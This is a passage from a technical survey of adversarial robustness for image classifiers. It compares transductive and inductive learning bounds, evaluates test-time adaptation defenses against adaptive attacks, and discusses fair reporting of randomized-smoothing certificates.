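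Future examples and removed examples are random draws from the same population, so they are interchangeable. The expected robust risk after training on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. This argument avoids the problem that made the earlier conversion fail, because the adversary can already make a separate, fully targeted attack on each removed example. To get a bound that holds with high probability rather than only on average, the learner takes a further majority vote over classifiers trained on initial segments of the data.

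Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently proved the same rate slightly earlier, assuming a perfect hypothesis exists. His learner draws its subsets with replacement, as in ordinary bagging, and his analysis is different. He shows that the share of hypotheses that are wrong at the worst perturbation of a typical example shrinks in proportion to d/n, even when the robust risk of each hypothesis does not.

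The exponential gap of 2021 was therefore between two known upper bounds, not between what transductive and inductive learners can achieve. The new rate also applies in the transductive setting, again for radius γ, because a developer can use any inductive learner on a batch.

With constants included, the inductive bound of 60d/m is 6.0 percent for d = 10 and 10,000 training examples, compared with 1.43 percent for the transductive learner. The transductive bound stays lower until log₂(2n) reaches 60, which would take more than 10¹⁷ examples. This does not show that the inductive learner would make more mistakes in practice, because the transductive bound assumes a hypothesis that is perfect at radius 2γ, and the number 60 comes from a proof designed to be short. Neither bound is useful for a large neural network, whose VC dimension normally far exceeds the number of training images.

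### What still differs

The next table compares the transductive learner of 2021 with the bagging methods of 2026.

| | Transductive learner | Inductive bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Best hypothesis at radius 2γ | Best hypothesis at radius γ |
| Inputs covered | The batch received | Future inputs from the same population |
| Classifier | One member of H for each batch | A majority vote, usually outside H |
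| Computation | One search for each batch | On the order of d* training runs, once |
| Adversary may perturb training inputs | Yes | Not covered by the theorems |

Binomial bagging can use a random sample of the 2^m subsets, since running it on all of them is infeasible. In Montasser's version, on the order of d* + log(1/δ) training runs are enough, and they can be done in parallel. He also proves that this dependence on d* is unavoidable for some classes. For any learner that uses H only through robust minimization and makes fewer than d* runs, there are classes and distributions on which its robust risk exceeds 20 percent with probability at least one third, even with extra training examples. In the worst case with d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 runs, whereas a vote of three hypotheses is enough for ordinary learning. For linear classifiers, however, d* is about as small as d.

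The transductive learner's single search may not be easier. The learner has to find a hypothesis that is stable around the test inputs without knowing their labels, while robust minimization works from labeled examples. It also has to repeat the search for every batch. Montasser's lower bound does not apply to this search, so the theorems do not show which method takes less computation.

The transductive learner returns a member of H, which is a smaller advantage than it seems. Montasser and colleagues point out that one can replace any transductive labeling with the closest labeling that a member of H produces. If a perfect hypothesis exists, this at most doubles the error. A member of H chosen for one batch may do badly on all other inputs, so finding one does not contradict the theorem that proper inductive learners can fail.

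Some classes also have good proper learners in the inductive setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider classes in which a single hypothesis can match any majority vote on the inputs where fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent. For these classes, a proper learner succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on k × d × log k instead of d. For other classes, the deployed system has to run all the voters on each input, though randomized smoothing can still certify the result.

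Only the transductive theorem protects against perturbed training inputs. The inductive proofs rely on clean training examples. If the adversary could also choose the training inputs after seeing the whole training set, a removed example and a future one would no longer be interchangeable.

### A case with too few training examples

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* contains a theorem that seems to conflict with the 2026 results. The paper describes a task on which every inductive learner does little better than guessing, while a transductive learner makes almost no mistakes.

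The inputs have N dimensions and come from two Gaussians centered at vectors μ and −μ. The squared length of μ is N, and the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate is proportional to N^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to γ. The number of training examples is at most of order √N, with further factors that depend on γ and the target error.

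Averaging so few examples, with the signs of the −μ class reversed, gives only a rough estimate of μ. The resulting linear classifier puts clean inputs on the correct side by a margin of order N^(1/4). By slightly changing every coordinate, the adversary can shift the classifier's output by order γ√N, which is far larger than this margin when N is large.

The transductive learner proceeds as follows:

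1. Estimate μ from one part of the training data and keep the rest aside.
2. When the perturbed input arrives, tilt the estimate toward it to get a classifier that labels it positive, and away from it to get one that labels it negative.
3. Test both classifiers on the examples set aside, and return the label given by the better one.

This works because the received input contains information about μ. The adversary's small changes cannot remove the input's large component along μ or −μ, so tilting the classifier in the correct direction improves its performance on other examples.

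The theorem is consistent with the inductive bounds. These linear classifiers have VC dimension d = N, but the number of examples n is only of order √N, so a bound proportional to d/n is far above 100 percent and uninformative. The 2026 theorems give a number of examples that is always sufficient, but they do not rule out that extra information helps on a particular task with fewer examples.

A more serious problem with reading the theorem as evidence for transduction is that its test batch contains only one input. A fixed rule that uses the training data to label one received input is also an inductive classifier, because the developer can complete it in advance and run it on any input. Montasser and colleagues note that the robust risk of such a rule is the same in both settings. If no inductive classifier can succeed against an adversary who knows the training data, this rule cannot either.

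The separation must therefore come from a difference in what the adversary knows. The proof treats the examples set aside in step 1 as independent of the attack, although the adversary sees all the training data under the paper's threat model. The adversary could then choose a perturbation that makes the wrong tilt look better on those examples. The proof therefore establishes the value of labeled examples that the adversary has not seen, and an inductive system with the same secret examples would gain just as much.

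A large batch could still supply information that a small training set lacks. Thousands of unlabeled inputs would show where the two clouds lie, even after small changes to each coordinate, and a few labeled examples would then be enough to label the clouds. The theorem does not cover this case. The developer might get much of the same benefit by collecting unlabeled inputs before deployment, which would keep the method inductive.

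### Arbitrary test inputs, with the option to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) drop the limit γ. The adversary may replace test inputs with anything, but the learner may refuse to label some of them. If it had to label every input, no learner could do well, since the training data may contain no information about the inputs the adversary chooses.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* restates the guarantee as two bounds that hold together with high probability. The learner accepts and mislabels at most a fraction ε of the whole test batch, and it would reject at most a fraction ε of clean inputs, where ε is of order √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors.

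*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) describes the algorithm, called Rejectron. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Fit a hypothesis h to the labeled training data.
2. Search H for another hypothesis c that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on a large share of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which h and c disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

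Suppose the true labeling rule belongs to H and "a large share" means at least ε. If h mislabeled that many accepted inputs, the true rule would be a suitable c, and the search would not have stopped. So when the search stops, h mislabels fewer accepted inputs than that, whatever the adversary has sent.

Few clean inputs are rejected because the regions of disagreement contain no training inputs, so each region contains only about d/n of the population. Every round removes at least a fraction ε of the test batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and together they reject roughly d/(εn) of the clean inputs. Setting this equal to ε gives ε = √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 3.2 percent before constants and logarithms, compared with 0.1 percent for d/n.

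Seeing the test inputs can let a learner reject less of the input space. Many hypotheses may fit the training data but disagree with one another over much of that space. A developer who wanted protection against arbitrary inputs without seeing the test batch might have to reject everything in the area of disagreement. Rejectron needs to reject only the regions of disagreement that contain a substantial share of the batch. If an adversary sends many inputs to a region where the training data do not determine the label, the learner therefore has a reason to reject that region.

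The guarantee limits the rejection of clean inputs but not of perturbed ones. An adversary who changes every input in the batch, even slightly, may therefore cause the learner to reject all of them without violating the guarantee. A mail provider could tolerate this if it can hold suspicious messages for a person to review. A system that has to label every input needs a limit on the perturbations instead.

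## Defenses that update the model on the test batch

A mail provider can update its spam filter on the night's messages before sorting them. Several research groups have built image classifiers that adapt to the test batch in the same way, hoping that a network updated on perturbed images will classify them better. The sample bounds for transductive learners give little information about large neural networks, so almost all the evidence for these defenses comes from testing them against attacks.

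### How a model adapts

These defenses adapt to the test inputs before predicting. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two approaches. Input purification alters each image before a fixed network classifies it, while model adaptation alters the network's parameters or internal state.

A simple form of model adaptation uses batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each internal feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. A fixed network uses the means and deviations from training, while an adaptive one recomputes them from the test batch. For example, if all the test images are darker than the training images, the new means can compensate. Recomputing these values usually takes a large set of images from the same source, according to *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified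 Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021).

DENT (2021) adjusts the scale and offset of these layers in six gradient steps that make the network's predictions more confident. It restarts from the original network each time. RMC (2020) retrains the network for each test image on the most similar images in an adversarial training set, then uses the retrained network as the starting point for the next image. Its predictions therefore depend on earlier inputs, as in memory-based certification.

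### Why the original certificate does not carry over

A certificate for the original network covers changes to one input while the network stays the same. When the network adapts, a perturbation changes both the input and the model that classifies it.

Suppose a fixed model takes single numbers as inputs and labels positive numbers A and all others B. The input 1 then has a certified radius of 1. An adaptive version first subtracts the batch average from every input. The batch 1, 0.1, −0.1 and −1 has an average of zero, so adaptation does not change the clean predictions. An adversary who may move each input by up to 0.8 lowers the first input to 0.2 and raises the other three by 0.8. The average rises to 0.4, so the first input becomes 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and the system labels it B, although the adversary moved it by less than its certified radius.

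The adversary can also change the prediction for an input without touching that input. Raising −1 to −0.2 lifts the average to 0.2, which turns the untouched 0.1 into −0.1. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) identified this danger in adaptive networks, where a few manipulated inputs can change the predictions for harmless ones. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) proposes an attack that aims for errors only on inputs with a chosen trigger, so that the model seems to behave normally on all others.

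In the example, the first input is safe only if every input moves by less than 2/3. In a large batch with the same average, the safe distance falls to about 1/2, because the adversary can move the input one way and the average almost as far the other way.

A certificate computed after the network has adapted to the test batch does not prove that the clean image would have received the same label, even if the certified radius exceeds the adversary's limit, because the clean batch would have produced a different network.

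### Attacking the model that makes the predictions

If an evaluator computes perturbations against the fixed network and then lets the defense adapt, the experiment measures how well those perturbations transfer to the adapted network. A high score may only mean that they transfer badly. But attacking the adapted network directly is difficult, because every change to the batch produces a new network.

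Chen and colleagues, who described transductive defense as a one-round game, propose an attack that simulates the defender. Starting from a perturbed batch, it works as follows:

1. Run the defense on the current batch and store the resulting network.
2. Perturb the clean batch again to fool all the networks stored so far.
3. Repeat, then submit the batch that did the most damage to the network it produced.

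The attacker never sees the final network, but perturbations that fool many earlier versions are more likely to fool it. An attack on only the latest version is often weaker, because the network changes again before it classifies the new batch.

The next table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when the adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks on fixed networks. The third column gives the defense's accuracy when AutoAttack targets the fixed network, and the last gives its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

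| Defense | Fixed network | Defense, AutoAttack | Defense, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, adversarially trained network | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| DANN, ordinary network | 0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

DANN is a method for adapting a model to new kinds of data. Chen and colleagues tried it as a defense by training a new network on the labeled training images and the perturbed batch. The defense resisted every attack except the one that used all the stored networks.

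DENT's developers reported gains of more than 20 percentage points over adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tested DENT on seven adversarially trained networks, presenting the images in their natural order. Under the strongest attack, DENT's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below to 2.4 points above the fixed network's. When the attacker could pool the images and choose their order, DENT failed completely.

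Against DENT, an ordinary gradient attack on the fixed network did about as well as one that simulated the defense, as long as the ordinary attack was designed to produce confident errors. Croce and colleagues explain that AutoAttack does badly in such transfer tests because it does not make an error more confident once it has changed the label, so a slight change in the network can undo the attack. It also returns the clean image by default when it fails to change the label, so many of the "attacked" images in a transfer test may be unperturbed.

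### What remains of the reported gains

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses, seven that purify inputs and two that adapt the model, with attacks suited to each. Most of these defenses handle each image separately, so the study complements Chen and colleagues' work on defenses that learn from several test inputs. The table again shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| What the defense does | Reported | Re-evaluated | Fixed network | Running time |
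|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer with stable end states | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Corrects internal activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0% | 59 times |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Makes altered copies of the image agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518 times |
| Takes one learned purification step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
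| Makes the image look unperturbed to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Restores structure found in natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Adds noise, then removes it | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176 times |

The second row uses a smaller limit of 2/255, and its first figure comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test.

The fourth defense raises the score without making the network more robust. It changes each image to increase the network's confidence in the label it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, but high confidence everywhere leaves gradient attacks without a useful direction to follow. An attack that used only the predicted labels reduced accuracy to 66.6 percent both with and without the defense.

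Four of the nine defenses made an already robust network weaker. Croce and colleagues conclude that none significantly improved on static defenses (fixed networks with good adversarial training). The last defense raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0 to 33.7 percent, but it takes 176 times as long to run and falls well short of adversarial training. A better attack could lower all the re-evaluated figures further.

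Adversarial retraining gave the clearest positive result in Chen and colleagues' study. After the batch arrives, the defender trains a new network from scratch with fresh random numbers. The attacker had trained ten such networks and attacked them together, yet the new network was 54.1 percent accurate, compared with 45.3 percent for a fixed one. On MNIST, retraining raised accuracy from 86.6 to 94.3 percent.

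This gain may have little to do with the test batch. The attacker knows the weights of the fixed network but not those of the new one, so a defender who trained a network in advance and kept its weights secret might gain just as much. Retraining after every batch would still help if attackers could learn about the current network from its outputs.

### Combining transduction with rejection

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for adapting to the batch. Its learner may also reject inputs, and a rejection counts as an error only if the input is clean.

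Let x be a clean input and z the perturbed version, at most γ away. The proof uses a point q one third of the way from x to z. Suppose a classifier h gives the correct label everywhere within γ/3 of q, a region that includes x. The system rejects z if h's label changes anywhere within γ/3 of z, and otherwise returns h's label. Since q and z are at most 2γ/3 apart, the balls of radius γ/3 around them share at least one point. So if h is constant around z, its label there must be correct. Otherwise the system rejects z, which does not count as an error.

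The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class H makes no errors within 2γ/3 of any clean input, whereas Montasser and colleagues' learner without rejection needs one that makes no errors within 2γ. If the new learner finds a suitable classifier, its error rate has the same upper bound as theirs, which is 1.47 percent in the earlier example with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs.

The condition "if the learner finds a suitable classifier" weakens this result considerably. The learner does not know x or q, so it looks for a classifier that is constant within the full distance γ of every received input. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may not exist, and in the earlier example with clean inputs at 0 and 3, the adversary can ensure that it does not. The search is certain to succeed only under an assumption like the earlier one about 2γ. If it succeeds, the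 classifier is constant well beyond γ/3 around every received input, so the system rejects nothing in the batch. The theorem therefore does not show that rejection helps a learner who sees only perturbed inputs.

The practical version trains a network adversarially on the labeled training images and the test batch, using the network's own predictions as labels for the batch. It then rejects an image if a gradient attack can change its label within a quarter of the adversary's limit. Palumbo and colleagues attacked this defense with a version of Chen and colleagues' method that also tries to avoid rejection. On CIFAR-10, the defense scored 73.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for a fixed adversarially trained network with rejection.

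Palumbo and colleagues also compare the 73.9 percent with 66.6 percent for the best fixed network at the time, but that network had to label every image. Their defense rejected 20.8 percent of the images, and rejections of perturbed images count as successes. It may therefore have correctly labeled as few as 53.1 percent, about the same as adversarial retraining. The defense helps by rejecting many images that it would otherwise mislabel.

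Their experiments also separate the effect of training on the test batch from the effect of rejection:

| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Without training on the batch | With training on the batch |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| With rejection | 72.5% | 73.9% |

Rejection adds more than 20 points, while training on the test batch adds at most 1.4. On MNIST, training on the batch lowered the score both with and without rejection. Even without this training, the network was new to the attacker, which may be why it scored 9 points higher than the fixed network with rejection.

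### Contaminated batches in recent work

More recently, researchers have often studied how perturbing some inputs affects networks that adapt to ordinary changes in their inputs, such as a switch from photographs to drawings. In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) tested Tent, which updates normalization layers to make predictions more confident. They computed the perturbations on a separate network and inserted them into the stream of test images.

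On a set of photographs, the fixed network's accuracy fell from 95.0 percent when no images were perturbed to 59.3 percent when all were. Tent's accuracy fell from 95.9 to 40.8 percent, so adapting raised accuracy by about one point on clean images but lowered it by 18.5 points under attack.

The results with half the images perturbed suggest that, with Tent, the images in a batch affect one another's classification. A fixed network classifies each image separately, so its accuracy should be midway between its accuracy with no images perturbed and with all of them perturbed, and it was, at 77.4 percent. Tent scored 60.5 percent, below its midpoint of 68.4 percent. The gap was smaller on two other kinds of images and absent on paintings, and each result is an average of only three runs.

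Koziak and Guo's own defense, SAFER, makes four copies of each image, each altered by blurring or similar filtering. It discards the one of the five versions that agrees least with the others and combines the predictions for the rest. Tent then adapts the model to the combined prediction. With every image perturbed, accuracy was 90.8 percent on photographs and about 72 percent on paintings, where Tent alone scored 5 percent.

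An attacker who knows about the copies can average over them when computing the perturbation. Koziak and Guo tried this on the paintings, and SAFER's accuracy fell to between 6 and 7 percent. They limit their claims to attackers without access to the deployed model. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the current weights of a constantly changing model. But Chen and colleagues' attacker needs only the starting network and the update method.

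Evaluations of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, also often assume that the attacker knows the network's weights but not the defense. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports an average gain of 52 points from changing images at test time under this assumption. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) also computes its attacks on undefended CLIP and calls this the standard white-box evaluation, although "white-box" normally means that the attacker knows the whole system. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that even when attackers don't account for the defense, existing defenses of this kind lose much of their benefit as perturbations grow, because their corrections suit a narrow range of attacks.

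### A certificate for the whole path

A valid certificate has to cover every step from the received batch to the prediction. Let U be the clean batch and h_U the network the system produces from it. The certificate for input i must prove that

h_U′(x′_i) = h_U(x_i)

for every perturbed batch U′ the adversary could submit, where x′_i is the perturbed version of x_i.

Certifying such a defense is easy if it adapts to each image separately and always starts from the same network. Adaptation and prediction together are then one fixed function of the image, and randomized smoothing works for any such function. The system must add noise to the image first, then adapt to the noisy copy, and repeat both steps for every vote.

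The same approach gives a valid but weak certificate for a whole batch. The developer can treat a batch of m images as one long input, add noise to all of it, and run the adaptation again for each vote. The certificate holds if the perturbation to the entire batch is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). If the adversary moves every image by the same distance, that distance must be below σΦ⁻¹(p)/√m. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes in full agreement, the limit for a batch of 128 images is 0.95/√128, or 0.08 per image, and the system has to adapt 100,000 times. If the network carries changes over from one batch to the next, the certificate must also cover the earlier batches.

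### A joint certificate for training and prediction

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies a related process, treating training and prediction as one procedure. The adversary alters both the labeled training set and the test input, as in a backdoor attack, where poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a hidden signal. The certificate proves that the final label stays the same if the adversary changes at most R training examples and moves the test input by at most ρ.

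Both stages must be random. The proof measures how sensitive each stage is with a tool from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random procedure's output can reveal about its input. The privacy profile of a procedure M is the smallest δ(t) for which

P(M(X) in B) ≤ e^t P(M(X′) in B) + δ(t)

for every set B of outputs and every pair of inputs X and X′ that the adversary could exchange. If B contains the outputs that lead to class A, and A gets a share p of the votes on the clean data, then its share on the altered data is at least e^(−t)(p − δ(t)). The certificate holds if this exceeds one half for some t. The advantage of privacy profiles is that a computer can combine those of very different stages into one for the whole procedure.

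One version divides the training set into N groups and trains a classifier on each, as in the voting schemes against poisoning. It then adds Gaussian noise to the test input and takes the majority over all classifiers and noisy copies. If each altered training example affects one classifier, a share r = R/N of the classifiers is compromised. For this case, the theorem gives a radius of

ρ = σ[Φ⁻¹((p − r)/(1 − r)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − r)))].

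With no altered examples, this is the usual σΦ⁻¹(p). For N = 100, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 0.64 with no altered examples to 0.54 with 10 and 0.42 with 20. It reaches zero with 40, where the adversary could remove enough votes without changing the test input.

Another version trains with noisy gradients on random subsets of the data. The developer has to train many models to estimate p, and the proof requires checking R + 1 combinations of added and removed examples. The paper tests both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and states that the guarantees can reduce accuracy.

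These theorems do not directly cover adaptation to unlabeled test inputs, because they assume that the classifier depends only on the training set. The argument for separate groups could probably be extended to this case if the adversary controls only a few inputs in the batch. For example, to classify one input, a system could divide 128 other test inputs into 16 groups by their position in the batch, adapt a copy of the network to each group, and let the copies vote. Three perturbed inputs would affect at most three of the 16 copies. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the formula above would then give a radius of 0.43. But each copy would have only eight images to adapt to, and an adversary who could perturb every image would affect all the copies.

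Against that stronger adversary, a proof has to use the limited size of the perturbations. The paper does this for training data by adding noise to the training images, and its method of combining stages could in principle also apply to a test batch. The developer would have to add noise to the batch before adapting the network, and the proof would have to count the test input twice, because it is both part of the batch and the input to the adapted network.

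## Comparing certified results fairly

Comparing two certified scores is fair if both methods had the same access to the test inputs and labels, their certificates have the same failure probability, and the researchers state how much computation each method needs. A defense that trains on the test batch solves a different problem from a fixed network, even if both certified accuracies come from the same 1,000 images. Two graph models also solve different problems if only one of them trained with the test nodes.

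Researchers can fairly compare two transductive methods if both receive the same test inputs at the same point in the order of moves. The methods can use different amounts of computation, because a slower method may be worth the extra time, but readers need to know those amounts to judge a gain. In image segmentation, for example, localized smoothing did worse than uniform smoothing over most of the range when both could process the same total number of images.

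### Ten test images and two noise levels

Suppose a developer certifies ten test images with noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0. The table shows whether each predicted label is correct, along with its certified radius.

| Image | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, 0.40 | Wrong, 0.60 |
| 2 | Right, 0.50 | Wrong, 0.80 |
| 3 | Right, 0.80 | Right, 0.10 |
| 4 | Right, 0.90 | Right, 1.50 |
| 5 | Right, 0.60 | Right, 1.20 |
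| 6 | Right, 0.50 | Right, 1.00 |
| 7 | Right, 0.30 | Right, 0.80 |
| 8 | Wrong, 0.20 | Right, 0.40 |
| 9 | Wrong, 0.30 | Wrong, 0.50 |
| 10 | Abstains | Abstains |

The developer can get five different pairs of certified-accuracy scores from these results:

| Choice of noise level | Images at radius 0.25 | Images at radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 | 7 | 2 |
| Always 1.0 | 5 | 4 |
| The better level at each radius | 7 | 4 |
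| For each image, the larger radius with a right label | 8 | 5 |
| For each image, the larger radius, ignoring labels | 6 | 5 |

The third row takes the better result at each radius, producing a curve that neither classifier achieves. With σ = 0.25, the classifier certifies 7 images at the small radius but only 2 at the large one, and with σ = 1.0 it certifies 5 and 4. The curve is useful to a developer who knows which radius matters and can set σ accordingly, but it is misleading as a description of one deployed system. For example, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet results at radii 0.5 and 1.0 come from different noise levels.

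A curve that takes the best of several settings at each radius is a hard baseline to beat for a method that must use one classifier for its whole curve. The comparison is unfair if the new method's curve takes the best of several settings while the old method's curve uses only one.

The scores of 8 and 5 require using the labels to choose the noise level. For images 1 and 2, the developer picks σ = 0.25 because the other noise level gives the wrong answer. Each radius in the table may be correct for its own noise level, but the combined score depends on choices that a deployed system could not make, because it has no labels for new images.

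Without labels, a system can still pick the noise level with the larger radius. It then misclassifies images 1 and 2, because their wrong labels have larger radii than their right ones. It scores 6 at radius 0.25, one less than with constant noise of 0.25. Alfarra and colleagues' search has the same weakness. Súkeník and colleagues still call ignoring the label the scientifically correct procedure, because nobody may look at a test label before the final evaluation.

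Even the scores of 6 and 5 are valid only if the certificate also covers the choice of noise level. In Dual Randomized Smoothing, for example, an image does not count as certified at radius 0.75 if the system can certify the noise level chosen for it only up to radius 0.5.

### Choosing and certifying with the same samples

The usual failure probability of 0.001 applies to a single confidence bound. If a developer certifies an image at ten noise levels, each with this failure probability, and reports the largest radius, the probability of a false result can be as high as 0.01. This is because choosing the largest radius tends to select bounds that came out too high.

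In the worst case, all ten noise levels have the same true radius, say 1.0. A valid bound then gives a radius of at most 1.0, and a failed bound gives a larger one. The largest of the ten radii is therefore too large whenever any bound fails. If the samples are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 0.01. On 10,000 images, about 100 reported radii would be larger than the true vote shares justify, compared with 10 for a single noise level.

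The developer can restore the original guarantee by lowering each bound's failure probability to 0.0001, which keeps the total at or below 0.001 by the union bound. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share becomes 0.0001^(1/100,000), and the largest possible radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. If 1,000 copies disagree, the radius falls only from 2.29σ to 2.28σ.

With samples of this size, the correction is too small to explain a gain of several points in certified accuracy. It matters more when samples are small. With 100 copies in full agreement, it lowers the radius from 1.50σ to 1.35σ.

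The other solution is to use fresh samples after the selection. The developer could draw 1,000 copies at each of the ten noise levels, pick the most promising level, and then certify the image with 100,000 new copies at that level. Because the new copies didn't influence the choice, the final bound can use the full 0.001. This takes 110,000 runs of the network, while certifying fully at all ten levels takes a million. If the small samples lead to a poor choice, the radius is smaller than it could be, but the bound is still valid. The standard certification procedure already uses separate samples to pick the candidate class.

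Neither solution makes a certificate cover the noise level that the system would choose after an attack.

A fair comparison also requires using the same kind of confidence bound for all results. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the standard binomial bound is more conservative than necessary. Since n votes have only n + 1 possible outcomes, the bound cannot fail with probability exactly α for every true share p. If p is above α^(1/n), the bound never fails, because even a unanimous vote gives a bound below p.

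Voráček removes this slack, making the failure probability exactly α, by drawing one extra random number W uniformly between 0 and 1. For a unanimous vote, the new bound is (α/W)^(1/n) whenever W exceeds α. The standard bound is the special case W = 1. With 100,000 copies and W = 0.5, the largest radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. But a developer who redrew W until it was small would make the same selection error.

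### Choosing the number of noisy copies for each image

In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen and colleagues use a small pilot sample to decide how many noisy copies each image needs. To keep the comparison fair in computation, they test this method against a uniform reduction that uses the same average number of copies. The next table shows their results on 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, with the expected loss of radius limited to 0.05 relative to a full run of 100,000 copies.

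| Measure | Same number for every image | Number chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies | 26,000 | 25,987 |
| Running time | 250 minutes | 250 minutes |
| Largest loss of radius | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Certified accuracy at 0 | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Certified accuracy at 1.0 | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Certified accuracy at 2.0 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Certified accuracy at 3.0 | 16.6% | 17.4% |
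| Certified accuracy at 3.5 | 0% | 13.4% |
| Average certified radius | 0.917 | 0.958 |

The full run took 962 minutes, so both methods save about three quarters of the time. Choosing the number of copies for each image preserves the largest radii but slightly lowers certified accuracy at small ones. If the vote share were known, staying within 0.05 of the full radius would take about 82,000 copies for an image with a unanimous vote and about 4,000 for one with a share of 0.6. The method therefore saves the most time on images with narrow majorities, though a few of them lose their certificates.

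Limiting the relative loss works better for these images. When Chen and colleagues limited the expected loss to 1 percent of each radius, certified accuracy at every radius they list was at least as high as with the uniform reduction. But this reduced the number of copies by only about a third.

Varying the number of copies changes only how precisely the system estimates the smoothed classifier g, so it does not threaten soundness the way varying the noise does. An adversary may still be able to slow the system down by pushing the vote close to a decision threshold, where a clear result requires more copies.

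The stopping rule affects the failure probability, because a certifier who recomputes an ordinary bound after every vote and stops when it looks good enough is selecting from many bounds. If sampling went on forever, one of these bounds would eventually exceed the true share. Chen and colleagues avoid repeated checks, but their proofs do not account for reusing the pilot copies.

Voráček solves the problem with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and the probability that even one of these intervals misses the true share is at most α. The certifier can therefore stop at any time for any reason. With an ordinary interval, a certifier who finds that 100,000 copies were not quite enough cannot test again, because the first test used up the permitted failure probability.

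The simplest version recomputes an ordinary interval each time the number of votes doubles. The kth interval may fail with probability α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α. Another version uses an imaginary betting game. To test whether the true share could be some value p₀, the certifier proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each vote, bet a fraction (H + 0.5)/(t + 1) of the money on class A and the rest against it, where H is the number of votes for A among the t votes so far.
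3. Pay out 1/p₀ times the bet on A if the vote is for A, and otherwise 1/(1 − p₀) times the bet against it.
4. Rule out p₀ if the money ever reaches 1/α.

If p₀ is the true share, the game is fair, so the expected amount of money stays at one unit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If p₀ is wrong, the bets gradually adapt to the true share and the money tends to grow. The bets do not depend on p₀, so the certifier can test every possible value with the same votes.

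For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1.0 requires a vote share above Φ(0.5), or 0.691. If every vote is for A, the imaginary money passes 1,000 units at the 25th vote, and the certifier can stop. With a sample size fixed in advance, the certifier would have needed 19 votes, so being able to stop at any time takes only six more.

Voráček measured how many copies it takes on average to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image has a given certified radius at σ = 1.0, and compared the result with a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues. That method tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and divides α equally among the four attempts.

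| Radius | Four fixed stages | Doubling-type sequence | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

These numbers depend heavily on the network. After Voráček retrained the network with the same method, betting needed 2,206 copies at radius 0.5 instead of 531, and the four-stage method needed 4,150. The sequences still used fewer copies in every case.

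The saving comes from testing only whether the radius is at least 0.5. The certifier stops once it has established this, so its result doesn't distinguish a radius of 0.6 from one of 3. Voráček therefore considers it meaningless to compare whole certified-accuracy curves in this setting. The developer also needs to set a maximum number of copies, because an image whose vote share lies exactly on the threshold could take forever. Images still undecided at that maximum should count as uncertified.

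A certifier can also use a confidence sequence to limit the loss of radius, as Chen and colleagues intended, by sampling until the interval is narrow enough. In Voráček's test, narrowing the interval for the vote share to a width of 0.03 took about 21,000 copies per image on average, and a width of 0.01 took about 200,000, twice the usual sample. The rigorous version therefore saves computation only if the developer can accept a fairly rough estimate.

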